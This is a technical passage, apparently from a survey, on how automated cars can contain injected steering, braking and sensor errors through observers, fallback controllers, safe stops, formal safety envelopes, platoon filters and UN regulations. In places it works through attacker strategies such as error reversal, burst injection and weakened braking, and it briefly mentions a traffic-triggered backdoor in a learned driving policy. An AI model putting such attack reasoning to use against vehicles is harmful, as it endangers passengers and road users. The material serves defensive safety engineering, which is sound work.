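The mathematical guarantee covers only errors that change slowly and stay below a bound that the designer chooses in advance, between 0.05 and 0.2 radians. If an error exceeds the bound, the compensation becomes less effective and the car may become unstable. But setting the bound too high can make the steering switch rapidly back and forth.

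An attacker can violate either assumption. Suppose the observer on the example car is cancelling a steady error of 0.5 degrees, and the attacker suddenly reverses the error. The command still contains the old correction, so the wheels are now off by 1 degree. If the estimate adjusts at a constant rate over 0.24 s, the car turns about 1.1 degrees away from its path in that time. It then drifts sideways at almost 0.5 m/s until the controller corrects its heading.

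The simulated car was also easier to control than a real one. In the published matrices, each metre of offset accelerates the car back towards its path at 5 m/s², even with the wheels straight, which does not happen in a real car. The largest injected angle was almost 9 degrees, although Mousavi and colleagues consider their model valid only below 5 degrees. The simulation therefore supports the principle of subtracting an estimated error, but it is weak evidence of how far a real car would stray.

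### Switching to another controller

Switching to a different controller helps most when the fault is in the original controller or its input data. *PID-Piper* (2021) runs a learned controller alongside a robotic vehicle's main controller and lets the learned one take over during an attack. In tests on six vehicles, three of them real, the vehicles completed 83% of their missions despite the attacks.

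*Signal reconstruction and memory feedback control for path tracking* describes a method for cars that switches to a controller using trusted earlier data when the sensors are under attack. It improved sideways accuracy by 84% over methods that ignore attacks, which are a weak baseline. If the camera images are corrupted, a backup controller that doesn't use them would be a natural choice, but *AD²* leaves this to future work.

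If an attacker alters the steering command after the controller has computed it, the same attack will alter the commands of any controller the vehicle switches to. Switching can still help if the new controller steers more strongly against an offset, like the high-gain controller in the earlier example.

An attacker who injects errors in short bursts could make the alarm start and stop, switching the car repeatedly between controllers. Each switch can disturb the steering. For example, if the old controller's integral term has been cancelling a 0.5-degree error and the new controller starts without a stored correction, the full error returns at once. This error would move the example car 0.24 m in half a second if the new controller did not correct it.

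Engineers can reduce this problem by copying the stored correction to the new controller and by delaying the return to the old one until the alarm has been off for several seconds. The car could also stay with the backup for the rest of the trip. This prevents repeated switching, but after a single false alarm the car would use a controller that may drive less well until the trip ends. Formal switching rules can add a check that the next controller can keep the car safe, given its current position and speed.

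### Stopping without causing another accident

Regulations and standards call this kind of stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the stationary state at its end a minimal risk condition. Neither is necessarily safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a stop counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account. Several of them had previously simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions.

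On a motorway, the best braking rate depends on whether the steering still works correctly. In the table, the example car brakes from 25 m/s. The car behind starts at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 2.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s².

| Braking | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Gap needed by the car behind | Offset if a 0.5° steering error continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 104 m | 8.3 s | 15 m | 17 m |
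| 5 m/s² | 63 m | 5.0 s | 39 m | 6.1 m |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 3.1 s | 63 m | 2.4 m |

If the car behind is 50 m away, full braking leads to a rear-end collision at about 14 m/s, while braking at 3 m/s² leaves plenty of room. But if the steering error continues, the car crosses several lanes or leaves the road while braking gently. The car should therefore brake gently if its steering correction is working and hard if it isn't.

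Even after a well-controlled stop, a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit by a driver who notices it too late. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder removes the car from the lane but requires more steering. The example car needs 3.8 s and 95 m to move sideways by one lane width with a sideways acceleration of at most 1 m/s². A correction good enough to stop the car in its lane may not be good enough for pulling over.

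The hard shoulder may also be occupied. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) covers the "safe halt" of a driverless vehicle used on the hard shoulder, and estimates that the vehicle would encounter an obstacle there about once a week. If it failed to stop, it could hit a broken-down car or drift into the neighbouring lane. The paper assumes a sideways drift of 0.4 m/s, and at that speed the example car would use up its 0.9 m margin in 2.3 s.

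Continuing slowly avoids a stop in a dangerous place, such as a tunnel or a lane without a shoulder. It also gives the steering correction more time. At 10 m/s, an uncorrected 0.5-degree error takes 2.4 s to move the example car to the line, compared with 0.96 s at 25 m/s. But traffic following at 25 m/s gains on the slowed car at 15 m/s and closes a 100 m gap in 6.7 s. The attacker can also try again for as long as the car is moving.

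### After the stop

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and examine what should happen afterwards. A remote operator may have to decide whether the car should stay where it is, rejoin traffic or drive slowly elsewhere. The operator may be responsible for several vehicles, receive incomplete data and need time to understand the situation. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely but expect fewer with experience.

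An attack makes the decision harder because the car cannot fully test its steering while stationary. A gyroscope can reveal a wrong steering angle only when the car is moving, and a compromised steering unit may report a false angle. An attacker can also stay inactive during the check and resume once the car speeds up again.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The monitor settings in the earlier example caused about one false alarm per ten hours of driving. If every alarm led to a stop, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make about 1,000 needless stops a day. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge such stops by how often they occur, how dangerous the stopping place is and how often someone manages to get the car moving again.

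Subtracting the estimated error is workable with many more false alarms than stopping the car, because the estimate should be close to zero when there is no attack. Mousavi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.3%. If this rate applies to individual readings, which they sample 100 times per second, that is about three false alarms a second. This might be acceptable if each alarm triggered only a small steering correction, but the car would be unusable if each one triggered a stop.

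The car could therefore correct its steering at the first alarm and stop only if the deviation continues to grow. It cannot wait long, because with a half-second response time, the alarm for the half-degree error must already come within 0.25 s. It could brake gently while it corrects the steering, then release the brakes if the alarm proves false.

### When the fallback needs the compromised steering

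A learned correction, an observer and a backup controller all fail if they send their commands through a steering channel that the attacker fully controls. The brakes may still work, but at motorway speed braking alone is not enough to keep the car in its lane. With a 0.5-degree steering error, the example car reaches the lane line after 24 m. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it within that distance only from speeds up to about 20 m/s, or 16 m/s if braking starts half a second after the error.

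A faster car needs a second way to steer. A redundant steering system can have a second motor with its own power supply, control unit and data connection. This protects against the failure of one motor, but an attacker who can reach both control units through a shared network can alter the commands to both motors.

If both motors turn the same steering mechanism, the car must also be able to disconnect the faulty one, or the two will push against each other. A disagreement between two units isn't enough to identify the faulty one, but an independent gyroscope could help by showing which command matches the car's motion. After disconnecting one unit, the car has no backup. Kröger and Brettin note that current rules do not specify how a vehicle should handle this kind of partial failure.

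The brakes can also steer the car if they can act on one side only. For the car that Mousavi and colleagues simulated, a linear tyre model gives an estimate of about 1,250 N for the one-sided braking force needed to keep the car straight despite a 0.5-degree steering error, assuming the wheels are 0.75 m from the centreline. The 1,573 kg car would decelerate at only 0.8 m/s². In practice, braking one front wheel can also pull on the steering. The method gives no protection if the attacker also controls the brakes.

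Brettin and colleagues propose allowing a remotely operated vehicle to drive only in conditions where a dedicated fallback system can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the example car's only independent fallback were ordinary braking that took half a second to start, the same rule would limit the car to 16 m/s, the highest speed at which it would be sure to stop in its lane after a half-degree steering error.

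## Can a safety envelope guarantee a bound?

The 16 m/s limit for a car whose only fallback is braking is a simple safety envelope. More general envelopes describe a larger set of states from which the car can avoid a collision, and they intervene before the car leaves that set. Several have a mathematical proof that holds for any driving policy. But the proofs rest on assumptions about sensors, actuators and other road users, and an injected error can violate those assumptions.

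### How large must the gap to the car ahead be?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to drive with reasonable care into formulas. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. The car can still be in one, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

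For a car that follows another, RSS assumes the worst case within stated limits. The car ahead brakes at up to a_front. The following car has a response time ρ, during which it may even accelerate at up to a_acc, and then brakes at a_own or harder until it stops. If v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right).$$

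Suppose the example car and the car ahead both drive at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2, a_own = 4 and a_front = 8 m/s². The example car travels 12.75 m during the response time and 84.5 m while braking. The car ahead stops within 39 m, so the safe gap is about 58 m. With a response time of 1.5 s, the gap rises to about 99 m, because the example car travels further before it brakes and is moving faster when it starts to brake.

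The proof works by induction. When the gap becomes too short, the car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens during this response. A stopped car may set off again only once the gap is safe, so every dangerous episode starts and ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result for driving along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

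The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. If that car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the example car, following at a gap of 58 m, would hit it at almost 8 m/s. A designer could assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, but the safe gap would then be 97 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values, because the values determine how often the assumptions hold and how defensively the car drives.

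An injected error can violate the assumption about the car's own brakes. If an attacker weakens every braking command by 1 m/s², the car slows at 3 m/s² instead of 4 and needs another 28 m to stop. It would hit the stationary car ahead at 13 m/s. A designer who expected such an error could set a_own to 3 m/s² and keep a gap of 86 m. RSS covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the car's hardware and software work correctly.

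### Correcting one command at a time

A control barrier function applies the same idea to every command. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The designer chooses a function h of the car's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command u satisfies

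$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. A safety filter then chooses the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies this condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

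Suppose the example car must stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead, so h = D − 2v, where D is the gap and v is the example car's speed. The filter then limits acceleration to at most (v_f − v + αh)/2, where v_f is the speed of the car ahead. With both cars at 25 m/s and α = 0.5 per second, the filter allows up to 2.5 m/s² at a gap of 60 m and no acceleration at 50 m.

If an attacker adds an error of up to δ to the acceleration after the filter, h can fall up to 2δ faster than the filter allows, but it cannot fall below −2δ/α. With δ = 0.5 m/s², the gap can become at most 2 m shorter than the two-second rule requires. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) describes the general effect, in which the car stays within an enlarged version of the safe set under disturbances.

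*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) adds to the condition a term that controls how much the set can grow. In the example, a term of 1 m/s would make the car keep 2 m more distance in normal driving. This would fully offset an error of up to 0.5 m/s², but a larger error would still shorten the gap.

Alan and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on a full-size truck without a trailer, following a vehicle that braked hard. The truck's brakes did not respond exactly as the simple model predicted, and with the original filter the truck violated its safety condition. After they measured the discrepancy and allowed for it in the filter, the truck braked early and hard enough to keep its distance. The experiment had no attacker, but it provides rare evidence from a full-size vehicle, and the error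 arose between the command and the wheels, as it does in an action-space attack.

The basic theorem does not limit the size of the command. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is exactly two seconds, the filter in the example commands up to 6.3 m/s² of braking. A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² cannot satisfy the condition, so the proof does not apply to it.

The designer must also choose a set in which the car can actually stay. For lane keeping, the set must take account of sideways speed as well as offset, like the earlier alarm thresholds. If the car can steer back at b = 3 m/s², a suitable function for movement towards the line is

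$$h = 0.9 - y - \frac{v_y^2}{2b},$$

where y is the offset and v_y the sideways speed. A car 0.5 m off centre is safe if it isn't moving sideways, but it can no longer stay in its lane if it is drifting outwards at 1.6 m/s.

### How an error bound becomes a tube

The same kind of bound can protect a whole path instead of a single command. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, calculate how far a vehicle can ever stray from its plan. They treat the problem as a chase in which the plan tries to get away, disturbances such as wind help it, and the vehicle tries to catch up. In simplified notation, the largest separation is

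$$V(r_0)=\max_{\text{plan},\,d}\ \min_{u}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \ell\bigl(r(t)\bigr),$$

where r is the vehicle's state relative to the plan, r₀ its initial value, d the disturbance and ℓ the distance. The smallest value that the vehicle can maintain gives the radius of a tube around the path.

This calculation is slow, but engineers need to do it only once because it depends on the relative motion, not the particular path. While the car drives, the software enlarges every obstacle by the radius of the tube, and a fast planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles. Any controller may steer inside the tube, but a precomputed safety controller must take over near the edge. Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method with a simulated drone that flew between stationary obstacles in wind. The extended version, *FaSTrack* (2021), adds a simulated car.

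For the example car, the earlier estimate for an error that switches from side to side already gives a tube. If the steering error is at most e_max, a well-damped controller without delay keeps the car within about

$$w = 1.1\,\frac{e_{\max}}{k_p}$$

of its path, where k_p is again the steering angle per metre of offset. The table uses the high-gain and gentle controllers from the earlier examples.

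| Largest steering error | Tube half-width, high gain | Tube half-width, gentle controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 1.1 cm | 1.1 m |
| 0.25° | 2.7 cm | 2.7 m |
| 0.5° | 5.5 cm | 5.5 m |

With the high-gain controller and a bound of 0.5 degrees, the car stays in its lane if its planned path stays within 0.84 m of the centre. With the gentle controller, even a bound of 0.1 degrees gives a tube too wide for the lane.

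An error slightly larger than the assumed bound may push the car out of the tube, but only by a small distance. However, no tube is wide enough to contain a lasting error above 0.77 degrees, the most the example car's controller can cancel under the earlier limit of 3 m/s². The chase calculation has the same limitation, because its result settles at a fixed value only if the vehicle can always catch up with the plan.

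The tube also bounds only the distance from the plan, so it gives no protection against a corrupted plan.

### Checking each plan before the car follows it

To catch a bad plan, the envelope has to compare it with the road and the traffic. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does this while the car is driving. The goal is "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules.

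Reachable sets here contain every position that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds, whereas the earlier examples used them to find where an attacker could push the car. The software checks the planned trajectory against these sets and looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as a stop, that the car could begin after following the trajectory for one planning step. If both are safe, the car follows the trajectory for that step. If not, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that the software verified in the previous step.

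*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains why a car can keep a safe option available indefinitely. The car starts from a state with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre and accepts a new plan only if it leads to another such state. If the check rejects every new plan, the car still has a safe manoeuvre to carry out.

The braking rate of the fail-safe manoeuvre affects how often the check rejects a plan. At 4 m/s², the compromise chosen in that work, the example car needs 78 m and 6.3 s to stop from 25 m/s. At 8 m/s², it needs half the distance and half the time. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the software must predict traffic over a longer period, in which other vehicles could reach more of the road. The check therefore rejects more plans that would have been harmless.

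Pek and colleagues tested their method in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. In one test, the planner did not account for other road users, but the car still executed only safe trajectories. This strongly supports the idea that the envelope can be independent of the planner. The planner's output was wrong in this test, but the check still had the positions of the other vehicles.

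The car must also be able to follow the verified manoeuvre. If an injected error moves it 1 m to one side, the fail-safe manoeuvre starts from a state that the software never checked. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) therefore allows for disturbances to the car's motion and for uncertain measurements. The software then has to check that a tube around the manoeuvre is free of collisions, instead of a single line, and the check again covers only errors within the assumed bound.

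### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, has three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally drives. A decision module switches to a simpler controller with verified behaviour before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running.

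*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a rule that the high-performance controller may take over again only when the system is safe and stable. This gives a formal basis for switching between controllers, which an attacker could otherwise trigger with short bursts of errors.

The region in which the learned policy may drive depends on how quickly the switch takes effect. Suppose the example car is holding a steady offset when its policy suddenly steers outwards at the permitted 3 m/s². The verified controller takes over after T seconds and steers back at 3 m/s². The car moves 1.5T² metres before the switch and another 1.5T² metres before it stops moving sideways, so it needs 3T² metres of room.

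With a delay of 0.1 s, the deviation is only 3 cm, so the policy may drive up to 0.87 m from the lane centre. With a delay of 0.5 s, it must stay within 0.15 m of the centre, so the decision module would often have to intervene in normal driving. With a delay above 0.55 s, no starting position in the lane is safe.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind such a design for obstacle detection. Every action that passes the check must be safe. The car must start in a state with a safe fallback action, and each fallback action must lead to another such state. The safety software must also operate under the conditions for which engineers verified it. The proof is then short, because the car executes either an action that passed the check or the fallback.

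Perception Simplex, an earlier version, had a full stop as its only fallback, which reduced performance substantially even when the learned components worked correctly. The new design first sends the violated safety limits to the learned planner to get another action. The car uses the fallback only if that action also fails the check, so it should stop less often without any loss of safety.

### Limiting untrusted data in a platoon

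A vehicle can also contain an attack by limiting how strongly untrusted data can influence its commands. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024) applies this to a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together. Each follower measures its distance to the vehicle ahead and receives that vehicle's acceleration by radio. The radio data help it keep a constant distance, but an attacker may falsify them.

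The follower adds two accelerations, u_lin from its own sensors and u_ff from the radio data. A filter limits the second:

$$u_{\text{ff}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le \dfrac{v_{\max}}{a_{\text{brake}}}\,v_{\text{closing}},\\[2mm] \min\bigl(\pi,\;u_{\text{ff}}^{\max}\bigr) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

D is the gap, v_closing is the speed at which it shrinks, and π is the acceleration computed from the radio data. v_max/a_brake is the time a vehicle needs to stop from its top speed, 3.5 s in the simulations. If the time to collision falls to that value, the vehicle ignores the radio data and brakes fully. At the intended gap of 6 m, this happens once v_closing reaches 1.7 m/s. The cap u_ff^max makes such emergency stops rare because the sensor-based part outweighs the false data before full braking is triggered.

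Lyons and colleagues simulated eleven vehicles travelling at 25 m/s, with false data on every radio link and no attack detection. Each run ended with emergency braking by the leader. They ran 1,000 simulations for each kind of false data and compared their method with a predictive controller and with the reachable-set method of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, which also limits how much an attacker can contribute.

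| Method | Safe when the leader braked: constant false data | Oscillating false data | Random false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller, shorter horizon | 54% | 28% | 50% |
| Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lyons and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues had no collisions during the attack and often kept the distances between vehicles steadiest. It failed when the leader braked because it limits the radio-based part of the command but assumes that the brakes can always deliver the sensor-based part in full. Both parts use the same brakes, which reach their limit in an emergency stop. A guarantee that holds during an attack can therefore still fail in an ordinary emergency that its assumptions do not cover.

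The filter prevents collisions, but an attacker can still change the distances between vehicles. With constant false data, the gaps varied between 4 and 8 m. In tests with four small robot cars, alternating false commands to accelerate and brake changed the distances but caused no collision. With attack detection on, the robots identified the attack within a few seconds and stopped using the false data.

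The filter assumes that the sensors and actuators are trustworthy and, in the basic version, that all vehicles brake equally well. A follower with brakes 15% weaker than the leader's would need 7 m more than the leader to stop from 25 m/s. A gap of 6 m would then be too short even if both began braking at the same moment.

### Which assumptions can an injected error break?

These designs are claimed to keep the car within known bounds whatever the policy does. That holds only if the envelope has accurate data on the car's state, acts after the last point where an error can enter, and has working actuators.

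The envelope is calculated from the car's measured state, so a measurement error shifts the envelope away from where it should be. If the speed sensor reads 1 m/s too low, the example car keeps a gap of 58 m instead of the 65 m that RSS would require. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the distance error reached 38 m, so an envelope that used the corrupted value would treat a gap of 20 m as 58 m. For lane keeping, much smaller errors matter. The two position estimates that Shen and colleagues compared differed by up to 0.6 m in normal driving. If the envelope's estimate were wrong by that much, only 0.3 m of the margin would be left.

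An independent sensor helps, but it has limits. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues build on uses a laser scanner and a classical algorithm that is certain to detect an obstacle only if it is tall enough for its distance, which limits the speed at which the guarantee holds. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using lane lines from a learned network, but the researchers' new design allows it if the lane network and the obstacle network don't depend on each other's output. This condition protects better against accidental faults within a network than against attacks, because an attacker who alters the images from a shared camera could mislead both networks at once.

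An envelope cannot correct a command that someone changes after the envelope has checked it. The calculations above show that barrier functions and tubes tolerate errors added after the check if the designer knows how large they can be. But if an attacker can replace the command entirely, only the actuator's full range limits the error, and no useful bound remains. A designer can reduce this risk by placing the check as close to the motor as possible, for example in the steering unit. A steering unit usually has little information about the road, so it would also need a trustworthy connection to the sensors.

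A safety envelope can guarantee a bound only if the actuators can deliver the braking or steering that each fallback action needs. If the example car drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it can stop the drift within 0.17 m by steering back at 3 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 1.5 m/s², stopping the drift takes 0.33 m. The set of safe states shrinks as grip or actuator strength declines, so an envelope calculated for a dry road can be wrong on snow even without an attack.

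The constructions differ in which injected errors they can handle. The table assumes that the envelope has access to the real state and that the actuators work.

| Construction | Quantity it bounds | Wrong output from the policy | Error added after the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Gap to other road users | Covered, if the car makes the required response | Covered only if the assumed braking allows for it |
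| Barrier function | A safe set that the designer chooses | Covered | The safe set grows with the error |
| Tube | Distance from the plan | Not covered | Covered up to the assumed bound |
| Online verification | Positions that other road users could legally reach | Covered by the last verified manoeuvre | Covered up to the assumed bound |
| Simplex | States from which the verified controller can recover | Covered | Covered only if the region allows for it |

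Envelopes are therefore most useful against a corrupted policy. For example, online verification would reject the sharp left turn that the traffic-triggered backdoor caused, because the path crosses space that a real car occupies. Envelopes cannot stop an attack that leads a car safely to the wrong destination.

The guarantee also requires other road users to behave as assumed. An attacker in another car could deliberately brake harder than a_front or break a traffic rule. The envelope's owner would then not be to blame, but the passengers could still be hurt.

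### What do envelopes cost in speed and comfort?

RSS would change the example car's everyday driving. At 25 m/s, a 58 m gap lasts 2.3 s and a 99 m gap lasts 4 s. Even ignoring the length of the cars, a lane could carry at most about 1,550 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 910 with the longer one. Under the same assumptions, the 30 m gap in the earlier examples would be safe only up to 16.6 m/s. A faster response therefore helps more than a stricter rule, because it shortens the required gap without weakening the guarantee.

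Tests with learned planners show that a protective layer doesn't have to slow the car down. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that refines each plan from the camera-based policy VAD and checks whether the car's outline would overlap an obstacle. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and route completion rose by 16 points. Because the car drove about 21% further, collisions per kilometre fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62. With the same settings, the layer also reduced collisions for two other learned planners.

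However, with 97 collisions on 220 routes, this layer does not guarantee safety. It improves plans but does not prove that a safe fallback always exists. On the first 36 routes, removing the overlap check raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance, though with so few collisions the difference could be chance. Without the term that rewards progress, there were only 2 collisions, but the car completed just 58% of the route on average, so a low collision count can simply mean that the car drove less.

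Formal envelopes have also protected learned controllers, though in simpler settings. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) used Simplex for mobile robots. The system stayed safe under injected faults and also protected a robot whose learned controller imitated recorded behaviour. A single verified controller can recover only from a limited region, which restricts what the learned controller can do. The system therefore chooses between several verified controllers and calculates the safe region to suit the situation. Jäger and colleagues prefer this to safety filters, which can make commands switch rapidly at the boundary.

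*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to a car whose decisions come from a large language model. The model supplies a ranked list of actions, and the software tries them in order until it can verify one. In parallel, it calculates a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The language model can therefore make a poor suggestion without endangering the car, but each rejected suggestion may lead to a slower or less natural manoeuvre.

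Guan and colleagues warn that a monitor that is too cautious can make a car freeze, while one that is too permissive adds little protection. Frequent emergency braking is uncomfortable and can cause rear-end collisions. They ask researchers to report what triggers a safety layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and traffic violations.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes the usual comfort test, which sets limits on six quantities, including forward and sideways acceleration, jerk and turning rate. The limits come from expert human driving and are meant for data recorded ten times a second with a particular amount of smoothing. A car that a safety envelope has brought to a permanent halt stays within all six limits, so a comfort score means little without a measure of progress.

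*Comfort by Construction* (2026) points out that a limit on commands does not ensure comfort either. For example, a given steering angle produces more sideways acceleration at higher speed. The paper therefore counts violations in the car's actual motion, and only while the car is driving.

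## What do standards and regulations require?

UN Regulations 79 (steering), 157 (automated lane keeping) and 171 (driver assistance) limit how sharply a working system may steer and require the manufacturer to plan for failures. Attacks fall mainly under Regulation 155 (cybersecurity). The designer of a safety envelope has to assume a maximum steering error, but none of these regulations specifies one or sets a maximum path deviation under malicious commands.

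These regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply them through type approval, an authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's documents before the manufacturer may sell that type of car.

### How sharply may the system steer?

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) covers steering equipment in general, including functions that steer automatically. *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a Level 3 function. The purposes in the table are partly inferred from neighbouring requirements, because the regulations seldom give the reason for a number.

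| Quantity | Limit | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration within the lane (Regulation 171) | 3 m/s² for cars and vans, 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries | Steering that the driver cannot control |
| Sideways jerk (Regulation 171) | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second | Sudden steering that surprises the driver |
| Sideways acceleration in a lane change (Regulation 171) | 1.5 m/s² on top of what the bend requires, 3.5 m/s² in total | Manoeuvres that other road users cannot predict |
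| Sideways acceleration in a lane change (Regulation 157) | A target of at most 1 m/s² on top of what the bend requires | The same |
| Lane position (Regulation 157) | The front tyre may not unintentionally pass the outer edge of the lane marking | Drifting out of the lane |
| Force needed to override the steering (Regulation 171) | At most 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg | A driver unable to take back control |
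| Force needed to override the steering (Regulation 157) | The manufacturer chooses and justifies a threshold | Accidental override |

Regulation 79 also has a limit of 3 m/s². According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, a proposal would have let cars exceed this by 40% for up to two seconds. It was meant to let a car follow a bend that tightened unexpectedly without confusing its driver or the traffic behind. The proposal was about ordinary driving, and a later document superseded it. Regulation 171 now lets a car exceed 3 m/s² if the system informs the driver, the driver is paying attention, and the car remains controllable and keeps to the speed limit.

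The figures of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ match the illustrative limits in the earlier openpilot example, where the car reached the lane line after 1.06 s. That calculation applied the jerk limit at every instant. A limit on average jerk over half a second only stops the sideways acceleration from changing by more than 2.5 m/s² within that time. An attacker could therefore command 2.5 m/s² immediately and increase it to 3 m/s² half a second later. If the steering motor responded instantly, the car would reach the line after 0.84 s.

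On a straight road, a constant steering error of 0.5 degrees could take a car out of its lane in about a second without breaking either limit. The error accelerates the example car sideways at 1.95 m/s², and even if it appeared all at once, the averaged jerk would be only 3.9 m/s³. The limits also apply to what the system itself generates, so they do not cover commands that someone alters after the software has applied them.

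The same is true of the 50 N limit. It ensures that a driver can overpower the system in normal operation, but a compromised steering motor might push harder.

The lane-position rule in Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a maximum deviation. It gives the example car about 0.9 m to each side, or slightly more because the tyre may touch the marking. The regulation also requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, but allows that a severe failure may leave it unable to meet the requirements. In that case, the system should aim for a safe handover to the driver. The 0.9 m limit is therefore least certain to apply after a serious steering fault.

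### What must happen after a failure?

Regulation 171 requires that the driver be able to control whatever the system does, even when it fails, and that the manufacturer allow for the driver's reaction time. The regulation mentions limits on steering output as one way to achieve this but does not set a reaction time. The earlier example showed that practical steering limits alone would not be enough with the 2.5 s reaction time that Chen and colleagues assumed.

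The rules on driver attention allow much more time than a driver would have to correct a steering error. Within 5 s of the driver looking away, the system must ask them to look back at the road. The example car travels 125 m in that time. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must make the warning more insistent within another 3 s and start a procedure to stop the car at most 10 s after that. The car may therefore travel for 18 s, or 450 m, with a driver who is not watching before this procedure starts. These rules address inattention, and a steering error that begins during the first 5 s could take the car out of its lane before any warning.

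Regulation 171 also requires automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off. This rules out one of the setups Chen and colleagues simulated, where emergency braking was unavailable while driver assistance was on. Cars must also have either lane departure prevention or a lane departure warning. But the assistance system may suppress emergency steering functions where the regulations for those functions allow it, so cars are less protected against leaving the lane than against hitting something ahead.

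Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to check itself continuously for failures and to ask the driver to take over immediately after any failure that prevents the system from meeting the rules. The driver then normally has at least 10 s to take over while the system keeps driving. The example car travels 250 m in 10 s. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At that rate it needs another 78 m to stop.

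Ten more seconds of driving with an uncorrected steering error would be far too long, so the regulation allows the car to start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure and to brake harder. The manufacturer must declare which failures count as severe. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder, but this requires working steering.

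It is unclear whether an attack counts as a failure under Regulation 157. Its examples of failures are a failed sensor and the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path, but when an attacker alters a command, every component may be working properly. The regulation separately requires the manufacturer to guard against tampering, and its cybersecurity section relies on Regulation 155.

These figures come from the 2023 text of Regulation 157 and the original text of Regulation 171. Later versions may differ, since a Council of the EU paper lists both, along with Regulation 79, among those the World Forum might amend in June 2026.

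### New rules for driverless cars

At the same June meeting, the World Forum approved the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision. It voted on the same requirements twice, once for each of the two international agreements that apply. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, while those in the 1998 agreement do not. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

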